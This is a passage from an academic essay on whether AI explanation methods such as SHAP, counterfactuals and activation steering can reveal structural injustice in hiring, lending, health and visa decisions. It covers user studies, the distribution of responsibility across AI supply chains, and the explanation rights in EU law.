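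Kilbertus and colleagues used the two scenarios above to prove that, even after people have agreed on the resolving variables, no criterion based on outcome data alone can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Under some standard assumptions, the data can reveal enough of the causal structure to settle the question. The two scenarios violate one of these assumptions, that variables are statistically independent only when the causal structure makes them so. The researchers argue that such violations arise naturally when people design predictors.

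They also describe how to remove the influence of a proxy feature, and the employer's hiring score shows what this requires. Treat the career gap as a proxy for sex. Suppose that each extra year of gap changes a candidate's experience by β years, and that the score adds 0.04 per year of experience and w per year of gap. An extra year of gap then changes the score by

w + 0.04 × β

The gap has no overall influence if w = −0.04 × β. If each year of gap reduces experience by a year, β is −1, so the employer would have to add 0.04 points per year of gap instead of subtracting 0.10. If people with gaps have just as much experience as they would have had without them, because they started work earlier or retire later, β is 0 and w should be too. The employer's formula is the same in both cases, so one has to study people's careers to find β.

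An employer could also say that experience matters for the job, and that a candidate who has less of it because of a career gap should score lower. In the terms of Kilbertus and colleagues, that makes experience a resolving variable, and w should be 0 whatever β is. So the right weight depends on a causal fact and a moral judgement, neither of which the trained model provides.

Formal methods can represent social structure, since researchers can put access to care, childcare costs or school funding into a causal graph. (*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* notes that the word "structural" in "structural equation model", a common tool in this work, refers only to relations among variables.) A graph that included the spending per condition would distinguish world A from world B. But it would model hospitals and patients using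 information from outside the trained model, so it would not be a counterexample to the argument.

These graphs can depend on the procedure used to learn them. *Causal Humility* reports an experiment that applied three procedures for learning a causal graph to the same standard set of American census data on income. Pathways relevant to fairness were visible, absent or unresolved, depending on the procedure. The paper presents this as a demonstration, not as an account of what causes income inequality, and background knowledge could rule out some of the graphs. Still, an analyst who ran only one procedure might have reported its result with too much confidence.

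Better data would reduce some of the uncertainty about which arrows are correct and which causes are missing. But it would not settle whether to treat education as a legitimate qualification or as a sign of earlier disadvantage, because that is again a judgement about fairness.

### Whether the model already determines the output

Anyone who has the model's weights and a candidate's record can calculate her score without knowing the history of either, and childcare doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation. A computer scientist might therefore object that social structure has nothing left to explain. For the purpose of predicting the score, this is correct.

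Haslanger answers with the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Suppose Clyde stands up when the Queen enters the room. Her entrance is the triggering cause, which explains why he stands up at that moment but not why he stands up instead of clapping. For that we need the structuring cause, which is that he is her subject and etiquette requires subjects to stand. The two causes don't compete, because they explain different things.

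In the hiring example, a gap of two and a half years lowers the score by 0.25. The company's hiring history helps explain why a gap lowers the score at all, when a differently trained model might have ignored it. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that machine-learning systems are best understood as mathematical objects, which are not causal. If that is right, the arithmetic and the history compete even less as explanations, because the arithmetic can be complete without the history, as a proof that a column of figures adds up to 12 can be complete without explaining who wrote the figures.

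The objector may then reply that SHAP is a method for explaining outputs, so it shouldn't be faulted for failing to explain an injustice. This is a fair point, and it exposes an ambiguity in Smart and Kasirzadeh, who say that they want to explain outputs. The two-worlds example gives less support to their argument as a claim about outputs, because the arithmetic behind the score is the same in both worlds and a model-level explanation can describe it completely. The argument is much stronger as a claim about explaining injustice.

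One explanation often has to serve several purposes, so people can confuse the two questions. Huang and Grote separate three of these purposes. An institution may need to justify using a model, which depends on the model's reliability and fairness across everyone it affects. A rejected applicant may want to know what to change before she applies again, or she may want grounds to contest the decision. Advice to do another internship can help her apply again, but giving that advice assumes the decision was sound. To contest the decision, she may need to know about a feature she can't change, such as her race, or about an error that arose outside the model's internal logic.

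### Whether structural explanations are too vague

"Decades of systemic exclusion" is much harder to test as an explanation than a numerical attribution of −0.25, which at least has a definite meaning. Himmelreich and Lim acknowledge that sceptics regard talk of structural injustice as "causally free-flowing conjectures" that may be politically motivated. Haslanger concedes in a footnote that much about structural explanation still needs to be clarified.

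The complaint is partly justified. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the lower spending on Black patients to past exclusion, lack of access and underinvestment, but they do not say how much each contributed or what evidence would count against any of them. It is hard to see what an explanation adds if no finding could contradict it.

Himmelreich and Lim reply by breaking the general claim into hypotheses about medical staff, distance to clinics and patients' trust, each with consequences that researchers can check. If distance were the whole cause, the gap in spending should disappear among equally ill patients who live equally close to a clinic. If staff were responsible, the gap should vary from one doctor to another. If distrust were responsible, patients who trust the system should use as much care as anyone else. The hypotheses can also overlap. In the trial that Obermeyer and colleagues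 cite, patients took up more preventive care from Black doctors, which could have been because of the doctors' behaviour, the patients' trust or both.

Individualists have a more general worry about structural causes. As Haslanger reports, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit describe the complaint that it is unclear how structural factors could affect people except through their minds. *Social structural explanation*, a survey of the debate, distinguishes structural explanations that are independent of psychology from those that depend on it. Lisa's case arguably depends partly on psychology, since she has to know about the wage gap to act on it.

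This problem is less serious for a neural network. Researchers can follow each step from lower spending to smaller numbers in the records, from those numbers to the weights, and from the weights to a lower score. They could even retrain the model on altered records to see how much the score changes. Explaining why the spending was lower remains difficult, and the model doesn't help with that.

### A more radical view

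All of these arguments depend on a model having definite internal workings that an explanation can get right or wrong. In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mistufuji (2026) reject part of this view. They attribute three assumptions to mainstream research on explaining AI: that what needs explaining is inside the model, that people can discover at least some of it, and that the tools and the person using them have a negligible effect on it. In their view, explanations emerge from the model, the people interpreting it, the data, the tools and the setting together.

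They base this on the work of the theorist Karen Barad, who was inspired by quantum physics. When physicists send particles one at a time through two narrow slits, an interference pattern appears or disappears depending on whether they try to measure which slit each particle passes through. Barad concludes more generally that the observer, the instrument and the thing observed don't exist as separate entities before they come together.

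Explanation methods partly fit this description. With Integrated Gradients, for example, the choice of baseline helps determine whether experience appears to count for or against a candidate. But both results follow from the same weights, and anyone who knows the baselines can calculate one from the other. The example shows that the tool affects the explanation, but not that there was nothing definite to explain.

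The radical view also makes it harder to criticise a false explanation. One rule list that Aïvodji and colleagues built to make a model look fair was misleading partly because it often disagreed with the model's predictions. Anyone who makes that criticism is treating the model's predictions as facts, whatever tool a company uses to present them. Morreale and colleagues could answer that the company is responsible for the tool it chose, but people would still need something to compare the tool's output with.

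The same difficulty affects the two-worlds example, which depends on there being a fact about how ill the patients in group 2 are, even if nobody has measured it. Someone who thinks such facts don't exist apart from the practice of measuring them can't use the example to show that the model leaves something out. The argument for the modest thesis therefore works better without this philosophy.

Independently of this, Morreale and colleagues also suggest that software should present several explanations, even conflicting ones, and let people negotiate between them. A hospital could apply this to its cost records by presenting both world A and world B as possible explanations of the lower costs in group 2. The staff would then have a reason to test a sample of patients from each group for illness, which would distinguish the two explanations.

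## What explanations reveal when people use them to look for unfairness

Many researchers expect explanations to help make automated decisions fairer. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) identifies seven typical claims in 175 articles that connect explanations to fairness. The broadest is that explanations bring fairness, with no account of how. Three more specific claims are that explanations help people report a model's unfairness, trace its sources and correct it. The remaining three concern people's attitudes: explanations help people judge how fair a system is, make them see it as fairer, and let them adjust it to their own ideas of fairness.

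Deck and colleagues find many of these claims too vague. Others include no reason why the property in question is unfair, or overstate what the methods can do. Deck and colleagues are also wary of counting a better opinion of a system as a benefit in itself, since people ought to think worse of an unfair system once they understand it. In one study they cite, however, explanations increased people's trust and sense of fairness even though the scenario presented the model as unfair.

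### When a protected attribute has little importance

People often check a model for discrimination by looking at how much importance SHAP or LIME gives to a protected attribute. Demographic parity means that the model selects the same share of each group. Deck and colleagues argue that low importance neither guarantees demographic parity nor is necessary for it, though some of the articles treat it as a guarantee.

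The employer's hiring score, which subtracts 0.10 for each year of career gap and ignores sex, illustrates both points. If SHAP treats the features as independent, it gives sex a share of zero. But the women's gaps average 1.5 years and the men's 0.5, so if both have the same average experience, the difference between the women's average score and the men's is

−0.10 × (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.10

The employer could cancel this by adding 0.10 to every woman's score. The averages would then be equal, but SHAP would give sex a share of +0.05 for each woman and −0.05 for each man. An auditor who looked only at the importance of sex would approve the first formula and object to the second.

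Such a bonus would probably be illegal, and people disagree about whether it would be fair. The example shows only that the importance of sex as a feature is a bad guide to how a model's decisions affect women and men. The conditional version of SHAP would do better here, but Deck and colleagues point out that popular tools often don't account for correlations between features.

Using a protected attribute can also make predictions fairer. Richer college applicants can pay for coaching and retake an admissions test. If that adds 50 points to the typical score in one group, an uncoached applicant with 1,150 may be as well prepared as a coached one with 1,200. A model can learn to adjust for this if its inputs include each applicant's group. Otherwise, it will underrate the uncoached applicant.

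Deck and colleagues also question the moral assumption behind the importance test. Following Reuben Binns, they argue that anyone who objects to a model only when it uses sex directly assumes that all other differences between women and men come from personal choice. That assumption fails in Haslanger's story of Lisa, who gave up her job because the family could not afford childcare.

Explanations are more useful for finding disparities that selection rates miss than for comparing the rates themselves, which only requires counting. Suppose a bank refuses a third of its male applicants and a third of its female applicants. Counterfactual explanations might show that a typical refused man needed $1,000 more income to get the loan, while a typical refused woman needed $4,000 more. To find this, someone has to collect and compare many people's explanations, which a single applicant can't do.

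The explanations may themselves be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that this kind of unfairness deserves its own field of study, and that explanation methods that can only query a model from outside can't reliably certify that the model is fair.

### What people notice, and what they do about it

Even a faithful explanation helps only if readers understand it and act on it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people in the United States to judge, with the help of a biased model, whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers took real records from a lending website and assigned each applicant an invented sex, so that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women had repaid on time. The model was a logistic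 regression, a simple weighted formula, so the explanations could use its actual weights.

Some participants saw each applicant's sex. Others instead saw the applicant's college, which was a proxy for sex because some of the colleges were women's colleges. Each participant judged five women and five men. The model had approved two of the women and three of the men. About three in five participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant. Up to this point, the researchers had not mentioned fairness. The table compares the participants who saw the charts with those who didn't.

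| Effect of the explanations | Sex shown | College shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, on a five-point scale | −0.89 | No significant change |
| Participants who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model | +33 points | No significant change |
| Women approved | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men approved | No significant change | No significant change |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

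Participants whose charts showed that the model counted being a woman against an applicant were much more likely to call it unfair, yet they approved fewer women than participants who saw no chart. Those whose charts showed colleges also approved fewer women, and noticed nothing wrong. One of them justified a refusal by writing that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions. They cite a similar result from an experiment on rental housing, where explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after the researchers removed the model.

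The researchers then told everyone that the model had approved women at about two-thirds the rate of men. Some participants in the college group also saw a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. Among participants who had explanations, the two disclosures together raised the approval of women by 10 percentage points and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing by 22 points. But people who had both explanations and disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither, so the disclosures seem mostly to have undone the effect of the explanations.

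The disclosures contained information that no applicant's bar chart showed. Someone had to gather it by comparing approvals across applicants and finding out who attends which college. Even with this information, some participants kept trusting the model, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

That participant had a point within the experiment. The researchers had made the women less likely to repay, so anyone who followed the model would be right more often. Explanations raised accuracy by about 4 points when participants saw the applicant's sex and 2 points when they saw the college. The results are therefore good evidence that explanations make people agree with a model more. Whether that agreement is unjust depends on why the women in the records repaid less often, and here the researchers had invented the difference. The participants were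 paid volunteers judging one applicant at a time, and professional loan officers might behave differently.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) used a different task in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies, with an AI recommendation and an explanation of which features had mattered. Gallaga, summarizing the study for the University of Texas in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted features relevant to the task. The extra overrides came from suspicion of bias and were no more accurate than the others.

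Schoeffer and colleagues report that when the highlighted features seemed relevant, participants relied on the AI in a way that reinforced errors in line with gender stereotypes. Suppose a system mistakes a female surgeon for a nurse and highlights the words "patients" and "ward". A reader has no reason to suspect that the system would have guessed correctly if the surgeon had been a man.

Highlighting gender led people to resist the AI in one experiment, and sex-based explanations led them to follow it in the other. Both results can be true because the experiments made different comparisons. Schoeffer and colleagues' 4.5 points is the difference between two kinds of explanation, whereas Goyal and colleagues compared explanations with none. People may resist a model more when they see that it uses sex than when they see that it uses job-related words, and still follow it more than they would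 without any explanation.

### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

The participants who saw colleges failed to recognise a proxy they had been shown. An auditor of a neural network may not even know which part of the input to look at. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal is something in the input that predicts the recorded answer but has no meaningful connection with it. The paper mentions a network trained to detect hip fractures that relied on which type of scanner had taken the X-ray.

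The team trained neural networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. For some of the networks, they first added a marker to every training image in one class. The marker was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on all the children who had not reached puberty. To check that a network had come to rely on the marker, they added it to new images that the network had placed in other classes, and measured

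spurious score = P(network switches to the marked class | marker added)

The team counted a network as relying on the marker if this value was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every marker and class. They therefore knew what a good explanation should show.

When the test images contained a tag or stripes, feature attributions could reveal that a network relied on them. They were less effective for the blurred background, and they sometimes highlighted a marker that the network did not use. When the test images had no marker, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish a network that relied on one from a network that did not. This is expected for attributions, because a map of important pixels can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

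The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether a dog-breed network was ready for use. Some saw only the network's predictions, and others also saw one of three types of explanation. No type of explanation helped participants detect the network's reliance on a spurious signal unless the researchers had warned them that such signals were possible. Even then, only one type helped, and only when the signal was a visible marker. That type measures how far a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as stripes.

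This suggests that explanations are better for testing a suspicion than for forming one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to choose test images that contain the suspected signal. A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect signals that nobody knows about in advance.

An unfair cue can be harder to suspect than a hospital tag. An auditor who worries about race will think to check names and postcodes, but may never consider grammar. People also disagree about which cues are unfair. Relying on a tag that has nothing to do with bone age is clearly a mistake, but an employer might defend a penalty for career gaps.

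### What editing a language model's activations leaves in place

Language models can be easier to test, because a researcher can rewrite a CV and run the model again, but the result depends heavily on the test. Karvonen and Marks found that one open model, Mistral Small, favoured Black candidates by about 2 percentage points in a simple set-up and by 11 when the prompt included details of the company. When the prompt included Meta's details and asked for a plain yes or no, three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap, so an audit using only that prompt would have missed it. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top tenth of candidates.

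Karvonen and Marks moved the model's activations to the midpoint between the two groups, which reduced bias more reliably than instructions did. They found the directions for race and sex in artificial decision scenarios and used them successfully on real CVs. Deleting the directions seriously damaged some models, but the midpoint method changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points in settings that had shown no bias. Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, whom Karvonen and Marks cite, had earlier used another technique to erase race from the activations of two smaller models. It reduced bias by only about half and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

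Mechanistic interpretability is most useful here. The researchers located a preference inside the model and nearly eliminated it without knowing where it came from. If the injustice is that a model treats otherwise identical CVs differently because of a name, how the preference arose may matter little to the next applicant.

But the test behind these figures is

gap = P(interview | CV, Black name) − P(interview | same CV, white name)

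and bringing this to zero guarantees only that identical CVs get equal treatment. Suppose a model interviews everyone who has done an internship. Half of the white applicants have done one but only 30 per cent of the Black applicants, because most internships are unpaid. The gap is zero, and the model still interviews 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. No one could correct this by editing the direction for race unless the model were also using race. The employer would have to find out whether internships make people better at the job, and perhaps start paying interns.

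The method also requires someone to name the characteristic first. Karvonen and Marks found directions for only two races and two sexes, and did not test age, disability or pregnancy. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search, which found preferences about religion and formal writing, could identify some of the missing characteristics. An employer who rents access to a commercial model normally can't edit its activations, so they would depend on the developer to do it.

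### Explanation as diagnosis

Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, make perhaps the best case for using explanations to find injustice. They argue that an explanation can help people diagnose what kind of bias they face, and so decide whether to fix the system or change something in society. Kasirzadeh is also one of the main critics of model-level explanation.

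They rely on a classification by the mathematician Paola Lopez, who illustrates it with an Austrian model for predicting jobseekers' chances of finding work. The model gave explicit negative weights to being a woman, having care responsibilities and not being a European citizen. Nothing suggests that it was a neural network. The public employment service reserved its support for people with a medium chance, between 25 and 66 per cent. It expected people above this range to find work on their own and people below it to fail even with help.

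Lopez calls a bias technical when the data misrepresent reality for reasons unrelated to inequality, such as when a model uses records from before the Covid pandemic to predict people's chances after it. A bias is socio-technical when structural inequality causes the misrepresentation. The Austrian data, for example, recorded everyone as male or female, although Austrian law recognises other genders.

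Societal bias occurs when the data are accurate but the reality they describe is unjust. Suppose a woman and a man have the same qualifications, but employers' habits leave her with a 24 per cent chance of finding work and him with 30 per cent. Both predictions are correct, and under the Austrian rule he gets support and she doesn't. Lopez points out that such predictions could also expose the inequality. An employment service that saw them might decide to give her more help instead of none.

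Fahimi and colleagues turn this scheme into two questions for anyone who receives an explanation. Does the explanation reveal that the system based its decision on an identity category, such as sex, or on a proxy for one? If so, does that use of the category deviate from reality? If it does, and structural inequality is the cause, the bias is socio-technical. The provider can correct this bias, and the person affected may be able to challenge it under discrimination law. If the use of the category doesn't deviate from reality, the bias is societal and calls for political change, such as a different distribution of wealth.

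Fahimi and colleagues apply the questions to two fictional cases. In each, a company uses SHAP to find the three most important features and puts them into words. In the first case, an employer declines to interview an applicant because she has less than three years' experience in technology, went to an all-female college and can't program in Java. The college is a proxy for sex. They attribute its effect to training data with too few women's CVs, and suggest adding artificial CVs to balance the data. The case resembles a real recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool had marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

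In the second case, a bank refuses a customer a loan. The explanation mentions that she opened her oldest account ten years ago and has four credit cards but no real estate loan. None of these features refers to sex, but past discrimination has left women owning less property than men, so the missing real estate loan can be a proxy for sex too. Fahimi and colleagues treat the feature as a legitimate sign of financial reliability, which makes this a societal bias.

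They concede that the second diagnosis requires outside knowledge. The customer could use a simple calculation to estimate how much the feature matters for women as a group:

average disadvantage = points for a real estate loan × (men's share with one − women's share with one)

In an invented example, having such a loan adds 20 points, and 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women have one, so the loan makes women's average score 2 points lower than men's. An explanation could supply the 20 points, but the two percentages would have to come from property statistics.

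The first diagnosis also requires outside knowledge, though less of it. The fictional explanation includes the words "all-female college", but Goyal and colleagues' participants saw only the names of colleges, and most of them missed the connection to gender without further information. In either case, the SHAP values can't show the answer to the second question, whether the college penalty misrepresents the applicants. For that, the employer would need to know how well graduates of women's colleges do the job.

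Fahimi and colleagues admit that the two kinds of bias are hard to separate. They classify the hiring case as socio-technical because the law forbids employers from letting sex affect an applicant's chances. But one could also regard the data as an accurate record of an industry that hires few women, which would make the bias societal. Whether the data deviate from reality then depends partly on whether "reality" means how employers behave or how they ought to behave.

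The choice of explanation method also limits what unfairness people can find. SHAP can show that a system used a person's sex, but not that the system allowed only two values for it. A counterfactual explanation could reveal that limit. Recipients also need time, money and often allies to act on what they learn, so Fahimi and colleagues propose an established way for people to share their explanations with civil society organisations. An organisation that received explanations of a thousand refusals by one bank could look for patterns that no single customer would see.

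This defence is consistent with the modest version of the thesis. An explanation of the model can give investigators a clue they would otherwise lack, such as the real estate loan, but they then have to look elsewhere to learn what the clue means.

### How an explanation can protect a doubtful score

A customer who reads in the bank's explanation that she has no real estate loan may instead conclude that the refusal was reasonable, because most people accept property as a sign of financial reliability. Institutions can encourage this conclusion without lying. Deck and colleagues cite an experimental study which found that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to expose an unfair incident. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* warns executives that a company willing to deceive can also manipulate a biased model's explanations until the model looks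 fair.

Explanations may affect the officials who use a score as much as the people it describes. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, a post by the researcher behind a recent study of COMPAS, describes a judge who receives a risk score that may depend on biased records. The institution gives the judge's own discretion less weight than a number that people regard as scientific. A judge who follows a high score can point to it if anyone objects, but one who departs from it has to justify the decision personally and risks the blame if it goes wrong.

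In this situation, according to the post, an explanation such as "prior arrests" makes it easier for the judge to accept the score. It gives the judge a familiar reason to put on record, but it doesn't show that the score is right or the reason fair. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, for example. The post calls this "accountability washing" because a doubtful prediction becomes a decision the institution can defend.

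The explanation may also leave out how uncertain the prediction is. In *Uncertainty and Explainability for Equitable Recidivism Prediction*, Del Prete, Mashaallah and Amato trained a neural network on the COMPAS data and ran it repeatedly with random parts switched off to see how much its predictions varied. They report a systematic gap in uncertainty that affects minority defendants. A judge who sees only a score and the explanation "prior arrests" would not learn of this gap.

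The study of COMPAS is conceptual, and the post gives no measurements of how judges respond to explanations. Other officials have felt free to disregard a model. For example, caseworkers in the large pilot mostly ignored its recommendations for jobseekers. The trap may arise only where people get blamed for departing from a score. Researchers could test this by giving judges the same case files and scores, with and without explanations, and varying whether they must give written reasons for departing from the score.

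Goyal and colleagues' results make the worry more plausible, because their participants followed the model more closely after seeing explanations, even though nobody would have blamed them for disagreeing with it. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that explainability has to meet certain conditions before it can be a moral requirement, let alone a legal one, and that current methods often don't meet them.

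For decisions like a judge's, the post recommends replacing opaque models with "glass-box" models whose logic anyone can follow, and giving people effective ways to contest the results. It acknowledges that a glass box is not enough on its own. Goyal and colleagues' loan model was simple enough to count as a glass box. Participants could see how much being a woman counted against an applicant, and many objected, but they still approved fewer women than participants who saw only the model's predictions.

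## Responsibility spread over many actors, and the legal right to an explanation

Someone who concludes from an explanation that a model treated her unfairly still has to find out who is responsible. Her bank may have bought its scores from a vendor. The vendor may have trained the model on other lenders' records, which may reflect the wages and rents that employers and landlords set. Each of these parties can truthfully say that the others contributed to the unfair treatment.

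### Many hands

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many people "the problem of many hands". Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also left out hardware locks that protected patients on earlier machines, and operators had got used to uninformative error messages. Several people may be seriously at fault for a harm like this, but none of them caused it alone, so an inquiry that looks for a single culprit can end without holding anyone to account.

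AI companies divide the work further. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, describes products that depend on a chain of firms, each of which can see only part of it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, who tended to see ethical checks as a job for someone earlier or later in the chain. An engineer may build a general-purpose component without knowing what it will be used for, and the customers who use it may not understand how it works.

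Dividing the work can also hide a disparity from regulators. Suppose a vendor's model recommends 60 per cent of white applicants and 52 per cent of Black applicants, and an employer's recruiters then interview 50 per cent of the recommended white applicants and 44 per cent of the recommended Black applicants.

vendor: 52 / 60 = 0.87
employer: 44 / 50 = 0.88
whole process: 0.87 × 0.88 = 0.76

A regulator who checked the vendor and the employer separately would find both ratios above the usual American threshold of 0.8, although the ratio for the whole process is below it.

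### Responsibility without blame

We usually hold people responsible for a harm if they had enough control over it and knew what they were doing. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, argue that AI developers often meet neither condition. So many people and technologies contribute that no single developer can control the result, and even the engineers may not understand how the model works.

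Lin and Chen therefore turn to Young's social connection model, which she developed while writing about the anti-sweatshop movement. Under this model, people share responsibility for a structural injustice if their actions help to reproduce the structure, whether or not they are to blame. The responsibility is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together to change the structure. For AI bias, Lin and Chen say those responsible include chief executives, engineers, governments and ordinary people who use AI services or leave the decisions to others.

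This model covers injustices for which it would be hard to sue anybody. Lin and Chen report that in the United States, cystic fibrosis gets 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia. The diseases are about equally severe, but cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people and sickle cell anaemia mostly affects Black people. Funding influences which problems developers work on. If they build a diagnostic model only for cystic fibrosis, patients with sickle cell anaemia lose out, but there is no model to explain or decision to contest.

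Lin and Chen argue that shares of responsibility are unequal, in reply to the objection that nobody can enforce a responsibility that everyone shares. The worry is that a vendor could accept its share, point out that hospitals and patients have theirs, and carry on as before. Young proposed deciding what each person should do by considering their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. In the health care case, the manufacturer had to do more than a patient because it could change what its algorithm predicted and a patient could not.

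That reply identifies who should act but includes no penalty for refusing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to Young that if people have a duty to act and time passes without their doing so, they can be blamed for that failure. If the manufacturer knew in 2019 that its algorithm passed over sicker Black patients and had still done nothing by 2021, it would be odd to call the manufacturer responsible but not blameworthy.

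Young offered the social connection model as a supplement to legal liability, not a replacement, so the objection does not defeat it. The law can also deal with harms to which many people contributed without finding a single culprit. Nissenbaum recommended strict liability, under which a software producer pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, applies this approach to software. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but discrimination alone is not enough for a claim.

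### What European law requires someone to explain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in the preamble, which isn't binding, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

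When several companies shared a decision, they had a way around Article 22 of the GDPR. A credit agency could say that it only produced a score, and a bank could say that its staff made the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The Court settled much of the argument about explanations on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it, but telling the customer how far different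 personal data would have changed the result could be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

This right is stronger than many companies wanted, but the Court's example is a counterfactual explanation. The hospital could truthfully give a patient the same explanation in both hypothetical worlds with identical cost records, even though her group was denied equal care in only one. A court might read "principles" broadly enough to include what the model predicts. The patient could then learn that her score was a prediction of cost, but not whether her group's costs were low because of poor access to care.

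Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds another right. It covers decisions that organisations base on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. A person significantly affected by such a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help.

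| Rule | What the person can learn or do | What it reaches beyond the individual decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Contest a fully automated decision | Neither the target, the training data nor the institution's rules |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Obtain her own data and information about the logic | Her own data, and possibly the target |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Learn how the company used her data to reach the result | Her own data, and arguably the target |
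| AI Act, Article 86 | Learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Some of the institution's rules, but not the target or the training data |

Article 86 might have helped a Dutch parent more than a list of feature attributions, because the main elements of the decision would include the missing payment and the rule that let the agency reclaim everything. But the agency could have argued that its official never saw the score and so did not base the decision on it. Even a full explanation to one parent wouldn't have shown that the model selected people without Dutch nationality more often.

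Under the Act's timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but those duties are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right to an explanation arguably already applies in December 2026. A company could reply that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III. The Act also exempts many systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, so some people may not be able to use the right for years.

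Article 10 of the AI Act addresses the choice of target more directly. It requires providers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, and to examine the data for bias. A vendor that had to write "we assume that cost measures need" might have noticed the problem. But these requirements are among the postponed duties, and the vendor must provide the documentation to the authorities, not to patients.

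### A transparent model and puzzled applicants

A government can publish a lot about a model without helping people understand the decisions they receive. Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the official documents about this system with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

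The model is a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests that a person can follow. Canada's National Research Council praised its transparency in a review but recommended trying neural networks and other more complex models. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The system can find a routine applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse anyone. The officers don't see the model's rules or its analysis.

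The department also published an impact assessment. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long answer. The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights as "little to no impact".

One Reddit user described a friend who planned to spend about four hours in Canada between flights and had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop. An officer refused the visa, partly because the friend's finances were insufficient for the purpose of the trip. The user asked, "Is this not enough?" Others compared waiting times, which one said had risen from about 210 days to over 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused visas wondered whether to apply again before the birth.

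Das and colleagues identify three gaps between the documents and these experiences. Applicants don't know the criteria. They suspect that nationality and travel history affect their chances, while the assessment covers bias testing for gender but contains little about nationality or wealth. Delays affect jobs and families in ways the assessment doesn't measure.

The Reddit evidence is limited. Only about 5 per cent of the 3,227 posts were on topics specific to these visas, people who post about a refusal may not be typical, and the posts can't show how the model treated any particular applicant. The way the system works supports the criticism more strongly. A refused applicant given even a perfect explanation of the decision tree could learn only why an officer had to assess his eligibility, not why the officer thought 1,500 dollars was too little.

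### A right to test the system

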